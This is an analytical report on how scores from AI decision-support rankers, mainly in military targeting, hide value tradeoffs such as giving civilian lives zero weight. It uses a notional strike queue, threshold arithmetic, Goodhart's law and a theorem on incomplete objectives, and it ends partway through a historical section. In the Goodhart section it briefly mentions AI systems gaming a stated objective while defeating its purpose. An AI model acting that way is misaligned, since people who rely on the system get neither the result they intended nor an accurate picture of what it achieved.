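# How ranking scores in AI decision support carry unstated value tradeoffs, with military targeting as the main case

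## What a ranking system does in a targeting decision

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a human formally decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that specialists built by hand; developers now train many of them on large bodies of data. They have become a normal part of armed conflict, according to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), and their main use lies in planning, choosing targets and evaluating the effects of attacks. (The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, is the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war.)

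Many of these systems are rankers, which give each candidate a score and list the candidates in order for a human to act on. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices use rankers too. Anyone who works from the top of such a list accepts a value tradeoff, which means giving up some of one good to gain some of another. In targeting, the goods include speed, certainty about what the target is, damage to the enemy and civilian lives.

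### A notional queue

Take an imaginary brigade whose commander wants to stop rocket fire from a town. The armed group that fires the rockets stores them in ordinary buildings. The brigade's staff has drone video, intercepted phone calls and records of vehicle traffic for several hundred buildings, far more than anyone can study before nightfall. A ranker turns these data into a score from 0 to 100 for every building and puts the highest scores at the top. Six of the entries, with invented figures, look like this:

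| Site | Score | Hours since last observation | Civilians thought to be in range of the blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 30 | 12 |
| B | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 78 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 73 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 66 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 52 | 20 | 25 |

Only the second column affects the order. To produce that column, the developers collected data on buildings from earlier fighting and recorded whether an analyst had confirmed each one as a rocket store. That recorded outcome is the label, which a learned ranker is trained to predict. The software then searched the old data for patterns that went with confirmation, such as vans arriving at night, and it now estimates how likely an analyst is to confirm a new building as a rocket store.

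The objective is the quantity that developers build or train a ranker to predict, maximize or sort by. Here it is the chance that an analyst would confirm the building. The commander cares about something else, namely fewer rockets at a tolerable price in civilian lives, and the analyst's confirmation is only a proxy for that: a measurable quantity that takes the place of the thing that matters. Civilian rankers have the same gap. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the example of courts that want to know who will commit another crime but have records only of who was arrested again. Nor does the choice of proxy follow from the goal. An employer, as *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) points out, may have several outcomes to choose from that serve the business equally well and differ in how they treat protected groups. (Some rankers have no label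 at all, because experts write the scoring formula themselves. They still have an objective.)

The brigade's staff has set a threshold of 70, the score above which a building is eligible for action, and four sites score above it. Capacity is the number of candidates the staff can or must act on in a given period, and today there are aircraft for two strikes. An officer therefore opens the files on sites A and B, while nobody reads the files on C and D, which were also eligible. The officer studies the imagery, consults a military lawyer and recommends a strike, more surveillance or nothing. The commander then decides, and someone records the result.

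### Persons, objects and means of attack

The notional queue ranks objects, as does Gospel, an Israeli system that Wood and colleagues describe as locating and evaluating buildings, tunnels and infrastructure. Lavender, another Israeli system, ranks people. It reportedly combines phone metadata, social media connections and changes of residence into a risk score for each person. Once the staff has chosen a target, software can also rank the available weapons by how well each would do the job. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists weapon effectiveness, location and the reduction of civilian damage among the factors compared. The weapon ranking may therefore include civilian harm even if the target ranking did not.

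A high score means something different depending on which of these a system does. A building's use can change within hours. A person's membership in an armed group is usually inferred from behavior, and membership does not show that the person is important. The US Army doctrine manual *FM 3-60* (2023) reserves the term "individual target" for people who perform a unique or critical function for the enemy, and counts common soldiers as part of some other target. A score for likely membership does not measure whether someone performs such a function.

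The rankings can also affect one another. The US Army calls choosing a weapon to create a given effect "weaponeering". When staffs lack time to calculate the effects on every target, the Army instructs them to work through the targets in the order of the target list. As a result, staffs may not yet have worked out what a strike on a low-ranked target would do.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision-support systems into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe, though one system can do several of these. A ranked list is hard to classify this way. Each number in the notional queue is a prediction, but an officer with two aircraft and a list headed by site A will find it hard not to read the list as advice to start with site A. More broadly, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the common view that these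 systems merely augment human decisions, because militaries now use them to identify, select and nominate targets.

### The targeting cycle

The US Army defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the right response to them, and organizes the work into a loop of four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. In the decide function, the staff prioritize the targets whose loss would most help the operation and set standards that a sighting must meet before anyone engages it. Detect means finding those targets, confirming what they are and tracking them. Deliver means attacking them or taking non-lethal action instead. In the assess function, the staff estimate the damage, judge whether to attack again and use the result in the next round. A ranking system could be used in any of the four. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War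 Institute, proposes algorithms for prioritizing assets, recognizing targets, pairing weapons with targets and estimating damage. He reports that research treats time as the most compelling measure of such tools' performance.

US Army targeting doctrine accounts for limited capacity and uses thresholds with or without software. The Army writes that targets in a large war "far exceed" the resources for finding and engaging them, so it needs a priority list. It also sets thresholds for how accurate and recent information must be before an attack, which vary with the weapon. In its example, the staff must know an enemy artillery battery's location to within 150 meters to attack it with cannon, or to within a kilometer to attack it with aircraft.

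A candidate target goes through two checks, vetting and validation, before it is approved. Vetting tests whether the supporting intelligence is accurate. The US Army states that it does not assess compliance with the law of war, so a target that has "passed vetting" may still be unlawful to attack. Validation assesses whether attacking the target would comply with the law of war and meet the commander's own criteria, and the staff consult a military lawyer for it.

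### The three legal duties

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main treaty rules on whom and what a military may attack. These rules impose three duties that matter here.

Distinction requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage at the time. In cases of doubt, the treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. A score of 73 partly reflects doubt, but an attacker can't tell from the score how much doubt the law allows.

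Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains this rule, gives no figure for "excessive". *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) finds that state practice has made the rule part of customary law in both international and civil wars, so it also binds states that have not ratified the Protocol.

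Precautions are the steps planners must take before an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. One precaution is a rule about ranking. Under the ICRC text, when several military objectives would yield a similar military advantage, the attacker must select the one that endangers civilians least. If the staff had two strikes available and had verified both A and D as rocket stores of about equal importance, they would have to choose B and D over A and B. The list puts A first because it is sorted by likelihood alone.

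These duties fall on the people who use a system. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that they, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and it allowed that well-designed tools may help them reduce civilian harm. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists calculating expected collateral damage among the possible functions of such tools, so the civilian estimates in the last column of the notional table could also come from software. The staff would have to verify them like the rest of the table.

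### Where a value judgment can enter

A value judgment can enter the brigade's queue at five points. The label defines success here as a building that an analyst would confirm, whether or not destroying it would reduce the rocket fire. Attributes left out of the score, like the twelve people near site A, cannot move a site up or down; *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) records the term "omitted payoffs" for things that people care about but that the predicted outcome reflects incompletely or not at all. The weights determine how much a night-time delivery counts relative to an intercepted call, or would count relative to a civilian if the score included civilians. The staff's choice of threshold determines how many ordinary buildings they will accept among the candidates to avoid missing a rocket store. Capacity determines how far down the list they go, and a daily quota of strikes can lead them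 to lower-scoring sites that they would otherwise have left alone.

Such a judgment can be unstated in several ways. The developers may never have written it down. If they had records of confirmed rocket stores but none of residents, they may have trained the system on what they had without considering residents. The judgment may also be written down where the user never sees it. A design document might explain that a threshold of 70 lets through one ordinary building in five, while the officer's screen shows only site names in order. This can happen in routine staff work. The US Army has its staffs translate a commander's desired effects into default values in an automated system, and an operator who later accepts a default may not know what guidance it came from. Finally, the user may see the judgment without recognizing it as one. An officer who sees "91" beside site A is likely to take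 it for a measurement, like a temperature, rather than the result of someone's decision that residents should count for nothing.

An unstated judgment may be a good one, and a commander who saw it might approve it, but nobody has had the chance to review it.

### Wrong objective, wrong data, weak review

If the brigade strikes site A and kills the twelve people, at least three failures could have led to the deaths, and each needs a different fix.

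The objective may have been wrong. In that case, site A was a rocket store and the score was accurate, but the site ranked first because the developers had built the system to sort only by likelihood. Better sensors would only have made the score more certain. Alternatively, the data may have been wrong because a clerk had attached another building's phone calls to site A, or because the rockets had left in the thirty hours since anyone last looked. Or the review may have been weak. The file contained pictures of families going in and out, but the officer may have approved the strike without opening them because 91 is a high score. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it.

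A rough test is to ask which correction would have changed the outcome. If site A would still have come first with perfect information, the objective was at least partly at fault. If accurate records would have moved it down the list, the data were at fault. If a competent officer with enough time would have stopped the strike based on the evidence in the file, the review was weak. One strike can have all three faults.

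Label problems are the hardest to classify as failures of the data or of the objective. Arrest records can be complete and free of clerical error and still be a poor guide to who committed crimes, because police do not catch all offenders at the same rate. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* notes that choosing a target variable often means choosing between outcomes that people have measured more or less accurately, so the decision is about both objectives and data. This report separates the two by whether the record is true. If a file says "confirmed by an analyst", the data failed if no analyst confirmed it, and the objective failed if an analyst did but confirmation was the wrong thing to predict. The distinction matters in practice because a model can do well on its proxy and still be inaccurate about the true outcome when the gap between them is not random, according to research cited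 in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*.

Public debate tends to treat these failures as one problem. A single passage in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of automation bias, opaque models, statistical inference in place of legal judgment, false information and the reproduction of discrimination. These worries are all reasonable, but training officers to resist automation bias would not fix a discriminatory data set. Bruun and Bo's *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) observes that policy debates often mention bias but rarely examine in depth how it leads to harm.

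People place the most hope in human review, but there are two separate reasons for caution. First, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, having a human in the process does not guarantee that the human exercises much judgment, especially at the pace of a battle. The second reason applies even to an excellent reviewer. The officer in the notional brigade sees the files on A and B because the ranker put them on top. If the question on the form is whether site A is a rocket store, a careful officer will check, find that it is, and answer correctly without having opened the file on site D.

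## The value judgments a score implies

A commander who works from the brigade's list accepts the tradeoffs built into it, and simple arithmetic can put numbers on some of them. Working backwards from the finished list, one can calculate a consideration's implied weight, which is how much it would have to matter for the list to be in the right order.

### The threshold rule

The brigade's staff set their threshold at 70. To see what this implies, suppose that a strike gains B if the building is a rocket store and costs L if it is an ordinary building, compared with leaving the building alone. If p is the chance that it is a rocket store, the average result of a strike is pB − (1 − p)L. The strike is worth making when this is at least zero, which means when

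p ≥ L / (L + B).

Conversely, someone who strikes whenever the probability is above a threshold t, and never below it, acts as if L/B were t / (1 − t). A threshold of 0.9 implies that hitting an ordinary building is nine times as bad as hitting a rocket store is good. A threshold of 0.7 implies a ratio of about 2.3, and a threshold of 0.5 implies that the harm and the benefit are equal.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) credits the first derivation of this rule to a 1975 medical paper by Pauker and Kassirer, and notes that Elkan derived the same threshold for machine learning in 2001. It also mentions an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66 percent. If this is read as a strict cut-off, it implies that the benefit of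 treating a woman who would have developed cancer is about 59 times as large as the harm of treating a woman who would not.

Doctors do not agree on such ratios. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. At the usual threshold of 10 percent, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5 percent (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40 percent (three for every two).

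A statistical rule can also set the ratio without any discussion. The popular Youden index picks the threshold that maximizes the share of ill patients the model catches plus the share of healthy patients it clears. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two rates as equally important and implicitly sets the best threshold at the share of patients who are ill, which is 49 percent in their ovarian data. The index would therefore imply that an unnecessary operation is about as bad as a necessary one is good, which is far from what the clinicians thought.

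Stating the ratio openly is not hard. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) concerns software that advises whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal allocation sequence or route it elsewhere. The paper gives wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence a weight of 1 and wrongly removing one a weight of β, then derives a threshold of 1 / (1 + β). The main results use β = 0.5, which gives a threshold of two-thirds, but the researchers chose seven values in advance, from 0.1 to 9, so readers who think 0.5 is wrong can see what follows from a different value.

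So far the brigade's score of 70 has stood for a 70 percent chance, but the actual chance may be different. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in production systems, uses the term "implied threshold" for the share of cases at the cut-off score that turn out to be positive. If only half of the buildings that score exactly 70 are rocket stores, the staff are acting as if L equals B, whatever they intended. The share must be measured near the cut-off because an average over all the buildings above it can be misleading. If a design document reports that one in five of all the buildings above 70 is ordinary, the proportion is probably higher among those just above 70.

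A single threshold also implies that L/B is the same for every building. Dominitz and Manski criticize medical guidelines for a similar assumption, since the right threshold can differ between groups of patients. In the brigade's town, hitting an ordinary building does much more harm if families live in it than if it is an empty warehouse, so the rule would require a higher probability for a building with families in it. Dominitz and Manski also examine the common practice of having researchers supply the predictions and someone else choose the threshold. This works well if the prediction model is correct, but if the model has the wrong form, a threshold that would suit the true probabilities may perform badly with the estimated ones, and it can be better to choose the model and the threshold together.

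Defenders of ranking systems can fairly reply that human judgment implies weights too. The ratios implied by the clinicians' thresholds differ by a factor of almost 13, with no software involved. The economist Mullainathan describes a justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and the same judge varies from day to day. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that judges making bail decisions seem to respond to noise as if it were signal.

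This reply shows that removing a ranker would not remove the tradeoff, but not that the tradeoff is equally worrying with or without one. Judges who disagree make different mistakes, while a ranker applies one ratio to thousands of cases, including those where it is badly wrong. The ranker's ratio is easier to find and correct than the judges' ratios, but someone has to look for it first.

### Quotas

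A quota can change the implied ratio without anyone deciding to change it. If higher command tells the brigade to strike six sites a day instead of two, the staff must go down the list as far as site F, which scores 52. Striking site F is right only if L/B is at most 0.52/0.48, or about 1.1, whereas the threshold of 70 implied a ratio of 2.3. The order is only about the pace of operations, but the brigade now acts as if hitting an ordinary building were less than half as bad as before, relative to the gain from hitting a rocket store.

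*Technical Note* (2011), a paper on the costs of classification errors, treats this as a separate method of choosing a threshold, called "rate-fixed". The user fixes the proportion of cases to act on, so the cut-off depends on the supply of candidates and their scores. If the brigade struck its strongest candidates on Monday and found few new ones, it would have to go further down the list on Tuesday to fill the same quota, and the implied ratio would fall again.

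When the staff stop because they have run out of aircraft, their choice sets no lower limit on L/B. With two strikes available, they stop after site B, which scores 84, but they may well think that a strike on site C would also be worth making. Their choice to strike B shows only that L/B is at most 0.84/0.16, or 5.25.

### What leaving something out implies

The brigade's ranker sorts by likelihood alone, so it gives civilians a weight of zero. The consequences are easiest to see with two candidates. Let w be the cost of one bystander's death, measured in the same units as B and L, and let n be the number of bystanders whom the strike would kill. The full value of a strike is then

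pB − (1 − p)L − wn.

Candidate 1 has p = 0.95 and 15 bystanders, and candidate 2 has p = 0.80 and 1 bystander. If B = L = 1, striking candidate 1 is worth 0.90 − 15w and striking candidate 2 is worth 0.60 − w. A ranking by p puts candidate 1 first, which is right only if 14w is less than 0.30, so w must be below about 0.021. Destroying one rocket store would then have to be worth more than about 47 bystanders' lives.

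If w is between 0.021 and 0.06, both strikes are still worth making, but candidate 2 should come first. Between 0.06 and 0.60, only candidate 2 is worth striking, and above 0.60 neither is, but the list does not change with w.

More generally, the candidate with the higher probability and more bystanders should rank higher only if w is below (B + L) times the difference in probability, divided by the difference in bystanders. This limit falls as the probabilities get closer. With the same B and L, and assuming that a strike would kill everyone in range, site A belongs above site B in the brigade's queue only if w is less than about 0.012. In a long list, some pairs will have a limit close to zero, the value of w that the formula uses.

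*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommends that developers record the value judgments behind their thresholds and weights. The document grew out of the US National Security Commission on AI.

An implied weight need not be anyone's actual value. The brigade's developers may not think a rocket store is worth 47 lives, and the weight may exist only because the old records did not list residents. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, warn against a similar inference about recommender systems, which predict clicks as a guide to what people prefer, even though people can click mindlessly. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, goes further and questions whether anyone can infer values from behavior and express them as quantities. On her anthropological view,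 values emerge through social practice and lose their meaning outside it.

The objection is right about what the developers believe, but the calculation does not depend on their beliefs. It shows that if a bystander's life is worth more than 0.021 of B, the two candidates are in the wrong order. A commander can compare that figure with their own view even if the developers had none. Researchers can also estimate the weights behind real rankings, and if nobody accepts those weights as their own, that is a good reason to change the ranker.

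### Hard constraints

Schmer-Galunder's challenge is stronger against the assumption that a bystander's life must have some exchange rate. A commander may believe that no number of destroyed rocket stores could justify striking a working hospital. No finite weight can express this belief, because in a weighted sum a high enough value on one factor can make up for a terrible value on another. The standard term for such sums is "compensatory" (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011, *Ratings and rankings*).

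Designers can instead remove some candidates before the ranking starts. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from Britain's Government Analysis Function, describes setting a minimum for each criterion and eliminating the options that fall short. Horvitz and colleagues likewise advise developers to set logical limits based on outcomes that policy disallows. The legal duty of distinction works similarly, since no military gain makes it lawful to target civilians.

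Suppose the staff remove every site with more than ten civilians in range, which takes sites A and F out of the queue. Civilians still don't affect the ranking of the remaining sites, so a site that scores 80 with ten people nearby would rank above one that scores 79 with none. But an eleventh person would rule out the strike however valuable the target was, so no single weight per civilian can describe the rule. Choosing ten as the limit is also a value judgment, and the limit protects people only if the count is accurate. If the records showed nine people near site A instead of twelve, it would return to the top of the list.

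### Rescaling a column

The staff could decide to count civilians in the score after all. They would then need to choose a weight, and they might misunderstand what it means.

Suppose they weight likelihood and civilian safety at 50 percent each. Likelihood already runs from 0 to 100. To put safety on the same scale, they use the method that Paruolo and colleagues describe as the most common. The site with the fewest civilians in range gets 100, the site with the most gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion. At first, site F has the most, with 25. Then someone adds site G, an apartment tower with 250.

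| Site | Likelihood | Civilians in range | Combined score without site G | Combined score with site G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 12 | 71.5 | 93.1 |
| B | 84 | 0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| C | 78 | 3 | 83.0 | 88.4 |
| D | 73 | 0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| E | 66 | 0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| F | 52 | 25 | 26.0 | 71.0 |
| G | 40 | 250 | – | 20.0 |

Adding site G moves site A from fifth place to first, ahead of site B, and returns the original six sites to the order they had when civilians counted for nothing. Site G comes last, and nobody is going to strike it. The weights are still 50 percent each, but one additional civilian now cancels out only 0.4 points of likelihood, down from four. To keep the old exchange rate, the staff would have had to raise the weight on safety from 50 to about 91 percent.

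Decision analysts know this problem well. British government guidance, in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends "swing weighting", in which the weight on a criterion reflects both how much the criterion matters and how much the best and worst options differ on it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments that compared three ways of asking people for weights. Participants who stated importance directly did not adjust their weights to the range of outcomes, although they should have.

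People also read weights as shares of influence over the final order, which is separate from the exchange rate. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of the other two, teaching has one forty-ninth of the influence of publications, measured by squared correlation with the final score. Standardizing the columns corrects for the difference in variance, but correlations can still make influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has almost three times the influence of publications. In six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, they found that stated weights hardly ever matched measured influence.

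*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) proposes a formula for investment funds that corrects for the correlations so that each column contributes exactly its intended share. It would be a poor choice for targets because it adjusts the coefficients to the correlations in the data. If the staff recalculated it for each day's list, the number of civilians that offset a given likelihood would change from day to day. For a decision about lives, keeping that number fixed seems more important than keeping each column's share fixed.

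### Selecting the top of a list

An attribute can be unusually common among the candidates the staff choose even if the formula gives it no weight. Apartment buildings get more deliveries and phone calls than warehouses, so a score based on vans and calls may tend to be higher where more people live.

Suppose that the score and the number of residents both follow a normal distribution and have a modest correlation of 0.3. The top 1 percent of sites by score then average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean score, and their number of residents averages 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. For the top 10 percent the excess is about 0.53, and for the top half it is about 0.24. The more selective the staff are, the more of the harm omitted from the score there is at the average chosen site. If the armed group avoided homes and the correlation were −0.3, the chosen sites would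 have fewer residents than average by the same amounts. The staff cannot tell which situation they are in without data on residents, which the ranker left out.

In this model, the expected benefit and the expected harm both grow in proportion to the same average score, so if the ranker beats random choice for the top 10 percent of sites, it beats random choice by more for the top 1 percent. Whether this holds outside the model is part of a larger debate about Goodhart's law.

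### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to what matters once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens. In their basic model, a decision-maker sets a threshold and accepts everything that measures at or above it, much as the brigade does with its cutoff of 70.

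In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus random noise. Sites with very high scores tend to be good candidates whose scores were also raised by noise, so on average they turn out worse than they looked. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses players by height alone, and suggests that Bayesian statistics can largely deal with the problem by discounting extreme values. Discounting would correct the staff's expectations. It would not change the order of the list if every score were equally noisy, but it could move site A down if thirty hours without observation had made its score less reliable than the others.

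Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest values come from unusual cases in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they can handle. In the brigade's town, a wholesale market might get the top score because it has more night-time vans than any building in the training data.

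Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in the process that connects the measure with the goal. A teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills can raise their scores on two tests while making each score a worse predictor of the other. Similarly, the brigade might give analysts more time and video for sites with rising scores. The analysts could then confirm more sites, some of them wrongly, even if the number of rocket stores had not increased.

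Adversarial Goodhart arises when other people pursue their own goals. The armed group could learn that night deliveries raise a building's score and send empty vans to a clinic. A similar problem can arise on a commander's own side if analysts who get credit for confirmed sites become quicker to confirm them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. AI systems in laboratories have also met a stated objective while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming.

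Selection by score is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law, so they can affect a ranker even if nobody updates it and nobody outside the staff knows about it. The causal and adversarial kinds arise from how the staff and the enemy respond to the scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large, which is the tail of the gap's distribution. Long tails favor the strong form. If a few buildings hold hundreds of people while most hold almost none, assuming a normal distribution is too optimistic.

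### The theorem on incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective is certain to do harm eventually. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are too limited to increase them all. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to increase that objective as far as it can.

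Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If some of a missing attribute were left, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. A brigade that divided 100 analyst hours a day between finding rocket stores and checking for residents would end up spending none of them on checking if it cared only about the number of stores found.

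The researchers note that this outcome is not necessarily bad, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their second theorem adds two conditions that together guarantee harm. First, for any level of well-being, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this. Second, a missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually takes the person's well-being below any given level. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because for some incomplete objective the robot can follow a path that keeps returning to acceptable states.

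Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that ranks online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the designers include, users and designers together end up worse off than at the start.

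A fixed ranker in targeting meets only some of the theorem's conditions. Its objective is incomplete, aircraft and analysts are limited, and harm to civilians can be very great. Diminishing returns are also plausible, since destroying the tenth rocket store probably matters less than destroying the first. But the theorem is about a process that keeps changing the world until the objective can rise no further, and a fixed ranker only sorts existing buildings. No single choice from its list can do more harm than striking the worst building on it. The calculation about the top 1 percent is therefore a better guide here than the theorem.

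The theorem becomes more relevant if people keep optimizing the same score, because the organization would increasingly resemble the robot in the model even if the ranking software stayed the same. A staff could search more and more buildings for the same number of strikes, which would make the top scores more extreme. It could also move analysts, year after year, from checking for residents to finding targets, because only finding targets shows up in the results.

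Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the model prevent the harm. The robot can leave the missing attributes as they are, though they admit this is hard to arrange in practice. Or the person can keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, which works if the robot does not waste resources or change the world too much between revisions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with others that discuss limiting how hard a system optimizes. The assess function of the targeting cycle gives a staff regular opportunities to revise the objective, but they would have to review what the score counts as well as whether the strikes hit their targets.

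## Measures of success in war, from convoy defence to Vietnam

Armed forces argued about what to count long before they had software that ranks targets. Four of these arguments are well documented, and in each, somebody noticed that the measure omitted something important. Naval analysts in the Second World War settled the argument by changing their measure, but American nuclear planners kept theirs for about three decades after a Secretary of Defense questioned it.

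### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, enemy aircraft were badly damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Some ships received antiaircraft guns, but other units needed the guns too, and the merchant crews had so little training that they rarely hit anything. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, report that the argument over installing the guns went on for nearly a year. (Operations research uses scientific methods to give commanders and managers a quantitative basis for decisions. Both men had worked in the US Navy's wartime group.)

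Analysts first judged the guns by how often the crews shot down the attacking plane, which happened in only about 4 percent of attacks. This seemed to settle the matter against the guns. But the guns were there to protect the ship, so the analysts then compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had not. Planes under fire bombed much less accurately, both in low-level attacks and in dives. Morse and Kimball report that the guns cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half, and conclude that they were worth more than they cost.

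The comparison was observational, and it grouped ships that had no gun with ships that had one but did not fire it. A crew taken by surprise may both fail to fire and be easier to hit, so surprise may explain some of the difference. Still, the number of planes shot down was clearly the wrong measure, because it did not count bombs that missed because of the guns.

Analysts made a similar correction to the measure used to judge large convoys. The Allies wanted to get ships across the ocean, so the right measure was the share of ships lost. Large convoys had seemed to offer no advantage because, in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942, German submarines sank about as many ships per attack from a large convoy as from a small one. If an attack sinks three ships (an invented figure), a convoy of 30 loses 10 percent and a convoy of 60 loses 5 percent.

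Larger convoys also had more escorts. Morse and Kimball found that the number of merchant ships sunk per attack was roughly proportional to the number of submarines divided by the number of escorts. The number of submarines sunk was proportional to the two multiplied together. The number of submarines lost per merchant ship sunk therefore did not depend on how many submarines attacked, and it grew with the square of the number of escorts. The authorities made convoys larger, and Germany eventually lost so many submarines for each merchant ship sunk that it sent them elsewhere.

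Conditions favored the analysts in both cases. Everyone agreed that ships should survive, the analysts reported to people who could act, and new results came in quickly.

Even the number of ships saved was an incomplete measure, because it left out the cost of saving them. Early in the submarine war, about 600 merchant ships received nets to stop torpedoes. The nets could stop 85 percent of one type of German torpedo and 20 percent of another, or 59 percent of the mix that submarines carried. They covered three-quarters of the ship, so the expected protection was 44 percent. Only 25 of the ships encountered a torpedo, and ten of those were known to have had their nets in the water. The program saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes, at an initial cost of about twice their value. The analysts recommended that no more ships be equipped.

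Morse and Kimball also came close to producing a ranked list. For the second half of 1942, they compared ways of using aircraft against submarines by the number of ships that each hundred flights saved:

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Protecting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
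| Bombing submarine bases | about 1 |

They add that these figures alone are not enough to base a decision on. For example, commanders could sometimes divert bombers from other missions to attack the bases, but could not use the same bombers as escorts.

The method works less well when Morse and Kimball compare attacks on ships with attacks on cities. They reject the money value of the destruction as a measure because a building's price may differ greatly from its value to a nation at war. Instead, they suggest counting the months of labor needed to replace the munitions, factories or ships. They write that destroyed housing is perhaps less important unless it makes munitions workers less efficient. On this measure, the people who live in the houses matter only as labor. Morse and Kimball warn, however, that almost any practical unit prejudges the question to some extent, and that analysts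 must point out what they have omitted, such as the effect of bombing on morale.

### RAND's bomber study

In March 1950 a team led by Edwin Paxson at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, completed a study of how to attack the Soviet Union with atomic weapons. The team looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a single strike, given a fixed budget and a fixed amount of fissile material. After comparing about 400,000 combinations, they recommended large numbers of cheap propeller-driven bombers, many of which would carry no bomb and serve as decoys.

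Banzhaf (2020) writes in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part II* that RAND gave zero weight to the lives of the crews, which seemed impossible to quantify, and so preferred cheap propeller planes to the jets the Air Force wanted. Air Force leaders, many of them former pilots, were furious. The brigade's ranker likewise gives civilians zero weight by leaving them out.

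The charge is only partly right, because one of the study's criteria did count crew losses. According to Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, the three criteria were damage for a fixed cost regardless of losses, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. The third favored a heavier bomber, of about 170,000 pounds instead of 107,000, but Watts does not suggest that it favored a jet.

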